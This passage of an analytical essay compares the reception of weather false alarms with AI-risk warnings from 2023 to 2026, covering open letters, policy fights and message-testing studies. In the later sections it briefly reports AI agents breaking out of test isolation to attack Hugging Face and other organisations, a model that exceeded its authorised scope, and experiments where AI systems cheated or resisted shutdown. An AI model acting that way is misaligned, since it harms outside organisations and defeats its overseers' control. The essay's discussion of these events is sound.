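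This is the strongest evidence that false alarms lead to deaths, because it is based on deaths rather than survey answers. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning. Areas where tornadoes are hard to forecast may also differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure, such as how well residents can see a storm coming.

The official ratio also differs from what residents experience. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007), in *False alarms and close calls*, report that the national ratio for tornado warnings was 0.76 in 2003, so about one warning in four came true. They object that forecasters get no credit for a close call. If a tornado passes just outside the warned area, the warning counts as false, although people inside may have seen the funnel and been glad they took shelter. Forecasters in those years also warned whole counties at a time, so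 a warning counted as correct if a tornado touched one corner of the county, even for residents who saw only rain.

Surveys haven't established how false alarms affect residents' responses to tornado warnings. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people disagreed widely about what a false alarm was, and that their estimates of how often one occurred had little to do with the official false-alarm ratio. Yet people in counties with higher official ratios were less likely to take shelter. They may respond to false alarms without keeping count of them, or something else about those counties may explain the difference. Joseph Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found a clearer link. People who had experienced more false alarms and more missed tornadoes thought the warnings less accurate, trusted the weather service less, and were less likely to say they would respond. Reducing false alarms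 would therefore not protect trust if it meant missing more tornadoes.

Hurricanes seem to be different. In the summer of 1996, Hurricanes Bertha and Fran threatened the coast of South Carolina but came ashore in North Carolina. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) surveyed residents and found that the earlier false alarm had little effect on whether they left the next time. Jay Baker reached a similar conclusion in 1991 from surveys after many earlier hurricanes. Still, Mackie quotes a person in the path of Hurricane Sandy in 2012 who feared that people would "tune out because of all the false alarms before". The National Weather Service took this seriously enough to ask anyone who thought the storm was exaggerated to err on the side of caution.

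Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) tested the effect of false alarms in the laboratory, where they could control how many occurred. Participants faced a small version of the cost-loss decision, choosing each night, with advice from a computer, whether to pay to salt a town's roads in case of freezing temperatures. When the computer gave many more false alarms, participants followed its advice less and made worse decisions, but a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Participants who also saw the probability of freezing followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

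These results conflict less than they appear to. Tornado warnings are frequent and brief, and people who receive them may see nothing unusual outside. People in the path of a hurricane have days to watch it approach on television, see neighbours boarding up their windows, and learn afterwards where it went. They can tell that the storm was real but changed course, so the warning doesn't look like a mistake. LeClerc and Joslyn's participants had none of these clues, so the computer's record mattered more to them. Even so, only a large increase in errors made them noticeably less willing to follow its advice. Repeated false alarms about a common danger can therefore do harm, but a single one about a rare danger is unlikely to do much.

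### What explaining a false alarm achieves

Someone who has acted on a false alarm may feel foolish as well as annoyed about the wasted effort. Mackie takes this point from the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. In experiments described in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*, Breznitz had people prepare for a threat and then cancelled it, and they were less afraid the next time. Similar embarrassment may have kept Latané and Darley's students in their seats. Explaining a false alarm can show people that they acted sensibly on the evidence available.

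Mackie advises agencies to explain every false alarm, and writes that people who understand why one happened usually respond just as readily to the next warning. *Effectiveness of wireless emergency alerts for social distancing against COVID-19 in Korea* gives the same advice in its literature review. The advice is consistent with the hurricane surveys, but researchers have rarely tested it by giving an explanation to some people and not to others. Practitioners sometimes overstate what their sources show about the harm of false alarms. Mackie's note cites Barnes and colleagues for the claim that high false-alarm ratios make people less likely to act, but they question that conventional wisdom in the cited paper.

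The reason for a false alarm probably matters too. People can accept that a hurricane turned north more easily than they could accept the explanation in Hawaii, where an employee had mistaken a drill for a real attack and the state had no message ready to cancel the alert. An honest explanation of that kind of failure gives people good reason to trust the system less until officials fix it.

LeClerc and Joslyn's results suggest that stating the probability beforehand may work better than explaining a false alarm afterwards. If forecasters give a one in four chance of a tornado and none comes, a family can still see why half an hour in the cellar was worthwhile. Neither approach makes up for what people lose by taking precautions. Someone who lost a week's wages in an evacuation may trust the forecasters completely and still hesitate to leave the next time.

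## How warnings about AI have been received

Researchers who warn that advanced AI could escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity cannot check their warnings against past cases, as weather forecasters can with thousands of storms, and they disagree about how likely this outcome is. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, cite a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. By the cost-loss rule, even a 5% probability would justify any precaution that costs less than a twentieth of the loss it would avert. But the proposed remedies range from annual reports to a worldwide halt, and many of those giving the warnings work for companies that build the technology.

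### The open letters of 2023 and the turn of 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, but no leading laboratory paused. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement warned of an extreme danger in calm language and proposed no specific action.

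Politicians responded quickly. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the sentence in a speech that September. In October President Biden ordered companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models to the government, and in November Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

Many journalists and scientists were hostile. *Big bang, low bar* describes a *Nature* editorial that condemned "fearmongering narratives about existential risks", and a *Washington Post* article that quoted critics who thought the claims "sound closer to a religion than research". Both appeared within six weeks of the CAIS statement, so its calm wording did not spare its signatories from criticism, though the critics may also have been reacting to more alarmist warnings. A House of Lords committee was more measured. According to *How could the United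 Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated but accepted that it could not rule out a catastrophe.

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of the public agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing, given by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more, especially climate change. Some of these people may have believed in the danger but ranked it lower.

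American policy changed direction in 2025. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he returned to office, and in February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that opportunity was now driving many political decisions, even though the world was considerably closer to real danger than in 2023. He thought some of the people who had warned about AI were partly to blame.

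### Amodei, Mowshowitz and Soares on plain speech

In Amodei's account, some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, often through sensational social media accounts. Their language reminded people of religion or science fiction, and their demands were extreme. He thinks the backlash was bound to leave the issue polarised and gridlocked. His argument is strong because a warning about AI may have to hold attention through several changes of government, and if voters associate a danger with one political camp, the other has a reason to dismiss it. People who demand more than their evidence supports also lose credibility that they may need when the evidence is stronger.

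Amodei compares powerful AI to 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appearing somewhere in the world. He writes that a competent security official would probably call this the most serious threat in a century. He still asks people to admit that they may be wrong and to begin with limited rules that impose as little burden as possible. He would accept much stronger measures given "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger".

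Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, rejects this account in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He blames the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by people with power and money at stake, who he says were far more sensational than those giving the warnings. He cites the investor Marc Andreessen, who called AI the philosopher's stone. He adds that as time passed, people took their own survival as a sign that the danger had been overblown.

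Mowshowitz also objects to Amodei's word "doomerism", which he thinks lowers the standing of anyone more worried than Amodei without answering their arguments. Powerful AI will sound like science fiction however carefully people describe it, so anyone who avoids sounding strange must leave out what they expect to happen. He thinks Amodei does this himself by writing of "autonomy risks" instead of "AI takeover", which gives reluctant readers an easy way to avoid the subject. "At some point, restraint means no one hears what you are saying," he writes. He concedes that the 2023 pause letter was a mistake and that some proposed bills would have covered AI systems too small to need regulation.

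The reasons American politicians gave for opposing regulation support Mowshowitz more than Amodei. In his MIRI essay on courage, Nate Soares quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who feared that regulation would put the United States behind China, and Vance, who thought it would protect established companies from new competitors. Neither complained about religious language. But politicians don't always give their real reasons, and some did attack the people giving warnings. In August 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong, mainly because AI had not improved as explosively as some had predicted. Alarming language probably gave such opponents a useful label for people they would have opposed anyway.

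Soares has a different reason for speaking plainly. He believes that listeners notice when a speaker is ashamed of a concern and treat it as shameful too. He recalls encouraging the other guests at a dinner with an elected official to say what they really feared. The boldest suggested that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that self-improving AI systems might wipe out humanity, and that this could begin in as little as three years.

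Nate Soares's main evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Before publication, they asked many people to endorse it.

| Whom they approached | How they responded |
|---|---|
| Seven national security professionals | Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, one had no time |
| People with a slight personal connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke | Most gave a solid endorsement |
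| Famous people, by unsolicited email | Few replied |
| People who work in AI | Most declined to comment |
| Elected officials | Most declined to comment, though some praised it privately |

Soares is open about this selection, although he admits that he and Yudkowsky failed to keep a full record. Five out of seven is striking, but the sample is small and he doesn't explain how they chose it. The endorsers also risked little by recommending a book. The elected officials had more to lose and mostly kept quiet, and none of the members of Congress who had praised the book privately would yet do so publicly. The responses are good evidence that a blunt claim can win respectable support. They don't show that a hedged claim would have won less, because no one sent half of these readers a milder book for comparison.

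### What Amodei and Soares still disagree about

Soares's advice is about content, and he accepts that arrogance and overconfidence can cause a backlash. Someone could therefore follow it and still satisfy Amodei's wish for calm by politely telling a senator, "I expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone," and offering to explain why. The two men would still disagree about whether the prediction was right. Amodei thinks nobody can show from first principles that AI systems will probably turn against people, while Soares thinks the current race is leading to that outcome. Amodei wants limited rules while researchers gather evidence, and Soares thinks humanity should not be racing to build such systems at all. In terms of the letter about the dam, they differ over certainty and the action requested, so one would sound more alarming even if both were completely candid.

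They also disagree about what to do with a belief that seems politically unwelcome. Many people in Washington who fear superintelligence talk instead about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, because they expect this to be better received. Soares thinks listeners sense that the speaker is leaving something out, and that the speaker will have trouble making the larger claim a year later. Amodei would discuss the larger danger too, but would hold back the larger demands until the evidence improved.

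Commenters on the forum LessWrong raised practical difficulties with the MIRI essay. One thought it was a mistake to treat a claim as obvious when the audience has never considered it, since listeners may feel the speaker takes them for idiots. He recommended stating the concern plainly but acknowledging which parts listeners might doubt. Another, speaking from the perspective of someone who puts the risk at about 25%, wrote that he could not honestly say only that the race "is ridiculous and should stop", because some ways of stopping it might make matters worse. He compared this with Iranian leftists who were sure the Shah's regime should end but had not considered how much depended on what replaced it.

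A third commenter pointed out that people often hear that they should worry about something unlikely because the consequences would be enormous, and that they learn to ignore such claims. The cost-loss argument has the same form, so it can seem like a trick to listeners even when its arithmetic is correct. Soares agrees that appeals to a tiny probability do harm, and he thinks people who believe the danger is substantial should never make them.

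### SB 1047 as evidence for both sides

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required companies that spent more than $100 million on training an AI model to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. One of the drafters thought the bill failed because it was too bold. Soares thinks it failed because it asked for too little. He reasons that if its supporters really believed everyone might die, they would not have asked for what he describes as little more than annual safety reports. He reads the remarks by Cruz and Vance as a sign that politicians had mistaken the issue for the ordinary regulation of a new industry.

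A critic in the LessWrong discussion asked who would have changed sides to support a stronger bill. AI companies and investors had lobbied against the weak one, and he suspected that they had persuaded Newsom to veto it. Soares replied that he remembered expecting a bolder bill to be less likely to pass but better for public debate, though he said this memory could easily be hindsight bias. The drafter wanted a law and Soares wanted people to understand the danger, so they were partly judging the bill by different standards.

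A later bill supports the drafter on the narrower question of what could pass. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, by the same state senator, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It does not require outside audits or a shutdown capability. But the industry also preferred SB 53 for reasons other than tone. Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about SB 1047, endorsed SB 53, and Newsom could cite a report by experts he had appointed after the veto. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic had also argued for minimal burdens against SB 1047, which he considered remarkably limited already.

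### Experiments and polls about AI

Researchers who test messages about AI have mostly varied the danger described and kept the tone roughly constant. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, in a survey of 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Each respondent saw each message about three times on average, which let the researchers rank all 18.

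Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, and worst or second worst with most demographic groups. A message's theme mattered more than its technique, such as telling a story or appealing to a consensus. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives, but the survey did not test these explanations.

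The ranking also can't show that warnings of extinction fail to persuade. Someone who must choose among four messages has to put one last, even if all four convinced her. Three messages are a small sample of what could be said about a subject. One odd message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, and better-written messages about extinction might have done better. The result is most useful for campaigners who want people to sign petitions or write to their representatives. Trippenbach's organisation had earlier surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. Getting people to treat AI as a priority may therefore be harder than getting them to believe in the danger.

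Some critics worry that talk of extinction will distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Each group read five headlines about either existential risks, present harms or benefits, except for a control group, which read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that all groups read the same style.

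Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines had no consistent effect on concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing such harms. In the second, they seemed to lower the expected impact of these harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the drop was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment, where every group still considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

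This is good evidence that the public can worry about more than one kind of AI risk at once. It doesn't settle whether ministers, regulators or research funders neglect present harms after hearing about extinction, a question *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes is still open.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing style alone. Americans read seven or eight pages about AI that either did or did not describe the systems in human terms, such as "how they think". The wording made almost no difference to their views. A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards they took a more negative view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing, but the evidence on whether they had become more worried about losing control of AI was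 inconclusive. These results suggest that content can change opinions quickly. No comparison group read a calmer version of the same warnings, so the experiment can't show whether alarming language adds to the effect.

Greg Kestin and Soares studied how an audience responded when Soares spoke as plainly as he advises others to. In March 2026 he gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard, then answered questions from the audience and counterarguments from Kestin, a physics lecturer there. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed surveys before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The median exaggerates the change because people chose from seven broad ranges. The mean rose by only about six points, and 61% gave the same answer both times.

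Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. People who attend a talk called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are an unusual audience, and Soares was helping to measure the effect of his own talk. Still, many of those who knew least became more worried after hearing the claim in its bluntest form, which is some evidence that such claims don't repel everyone who isn't already convinced.

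*Effective AI Outreach* reports a pilot test in which 79% of participants said they were more concerned after about three minutes of material on catastrophic risks. People who are asked directly whether a text has changed their minds may give the answer they think the researcher wants, so this figure is weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly assigned groups. A randomised survey described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* found opinions much harder to move. In March 2024, researchers told different groups that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those given the earliest date were not significantly more alarmed than those given the latest.

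By June 2026 a large majority of American voters favoured regulating AI. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that 78% preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation, while 8% preferred no regulation. Respondents also preferred standards to a ban on more powerful systems, by 66% to 21%. A majority supported federal oversight in all eight differently worded questions, with support ranging from 59% to 78%. The questions also asked about different policies, so the range overstates the effect of wording.

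The survey also casts doubt on Amodei's claim that the issue had become culturally polarised, at least among voters. Some 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The question asked only whether people agreed and mentioned no downsides, which makes it easy to say yes, but this would inflate the figures for both parties. Voters' opinions therefore don't explain any gridlock among politicians.

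### The Hugging Face attack and the White House accord

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages when they should have been isolated, and about 700 had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

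The research firm Engagious was testing messages about AI at the time. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to a script. In late July the script cited warnings from Musk, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Liberals found them fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. The firm concluded that a real example had made catastrophic risks plausible.

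The two rounds are not a controlled comparison. The firm gives no group sizes, and it also changed other parts of the script, including an open admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. Participants in August compared the attack with *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, yet they took it more seriously than the July groups had taken the executives' warnings. So, despite Amodei's fear, a resemblance to science fiction doesn't always discredit a warning, at least when the speaker can point to something that has happened. Participants in the first round had also supported the proposed regulations whether or not they worried about a catastrophe, which suggests that a campaign for those rules might not need to persuade people that AI could cause extinction.

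Company heads then called for stronger measures than they had before. Employees had published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July, and on 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Amodei's change of position was consistent with his view in January that stronger measures should wait for stronger evidence.

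President Trump responded to the calls for restraint by saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported in mid-September. On 29 September, however, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord has no legal force. The same day, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. After Chernobyl, the parties also agreed first to the least demanding part of the remedy, but those conventions were binding.

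### Warnings from people who sell the technology

The heads of AI companies warn about something they build and sell, and critics see a commercial motive. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts them with the tobacco companies, which responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead draw attention to hypothetical future dangers, which makes present harms look minor and suggests that only their companies can control what they have made.

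Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. The letters of 2023 appeared while European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, a law the industry disliked. After quoting the CAIS sentence, von der Leyen praised the voluntary rules companies had written in the United States. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken the Act. None of the executives who signed the pause letter kept to it, and Musk founded his own AI company that year. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives secretly agreed on this strategy and thinks it more likely that they saw how well the story worked and kept telling it.

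A company can benefit from saying that its product is powerful enough to be dangerous, but timing alone is weak evidence of a strategy. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that the success of ChatGPT increased both investment in AI and concern about where it might lead. Hoes and Gilardi's results also count against the claim that such warnings distract the public, though politicians may be easier to distract. Many people who give the same warning have nothing to sell. Yudkowsky wrote about the danger long before these companies existed, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about it.

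The companies' lobbying is harder to interpret. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which seems odd if it issued its warnings to bring about regulation that would hold back smaller rivals. But its opposition fits Kayser-Bril's version, in which companies want politicians to fear the future and let the companies write the rules. Musk's support for the bill fits that version less well, because the bill would have applied to his own company.

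Some people have risked or given up money to warn about AI. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his shares had vested and warned that AI could kill everyone. Both men could be wrong about the danger, but their warnings do not appear to be a sales strategy.

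Companies' sacrifices are harder to interpret. Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and Reuters reported in September that it had shelved the release of a new model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. These decisions delayed products in a highly competitive market. But OpenAI made them after its agents had attacked another company, when carrying on as before could have brought lawsuits and regulation, so a company that cared only about profit might have done the same.

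However, Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This doesn't prove that its leaders disbelieve their own warnings, since they could think everyone should stop and still fear that stopping alone would give the lead to someone more careless. Soares includes such a statement among his examples of courageous speech, provided the speaker believes it. But listeners may still doubt the warnings. In Attari's experiments, people gave less credence to climate researchers who ignored their own advice, and the conservatives in Engagious's groups may have reacted to the executives in the same way.

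### Why the record can't isolate tone

The way people talked about AI changed between 2023 and 2026, but so did nearly everything else that could have affected the response.

| Period | Prominent warnings | Other changes | American government's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Pause letter and CAIS statement | ChatGPT had just made AI famous | Reporting requirements |
| 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | A new president, a strong Chinese competitor, heavier lobbying | Reporting requirements revoked |
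| Summer and autumn 2026 | Company heads ask for a slower pace | AI agents had attacked real organisations | Voluntary accord |

Amodei could argue that officials listened in 2026 because the warnings had become more measured and came with specific proposals. Soares could answer that years of blunt speech had prepared them. The Hugging Face attack might have produced the same accord however the warnings were phrased. The first two periods are no easier to interpret, because people used both styles at once. The pause letter, with its demands, and the one-sentence CAIS statement appeared about ten weeks apart, so nobody can tell which brought politicians to Bletchley Park or which provoked the hostile editorials.

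Soares's critic on LessWrong thought attitudes in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI systems had become more capable. Soares gave at least as much credit to experiments in which AI systems cheated or resisted being shut down, and to the people who had explained these results bluntly to members of Congress. He also recalled that congressional staff had received him warmly in the summer of 2023, before most of those results. Both men were relying on their own meetings, and officials who agree to meet someone like Soares are probably more receptive than most.

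Cause and effect could also run the other way. People speak more freely when they expect a friendly hearing, so blunt warnings would tend to coincide with receptive officials even if bluntness had no effect. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to randomly assign legislators to receive a calm or an alarming version of the same letter, then record how they voted.
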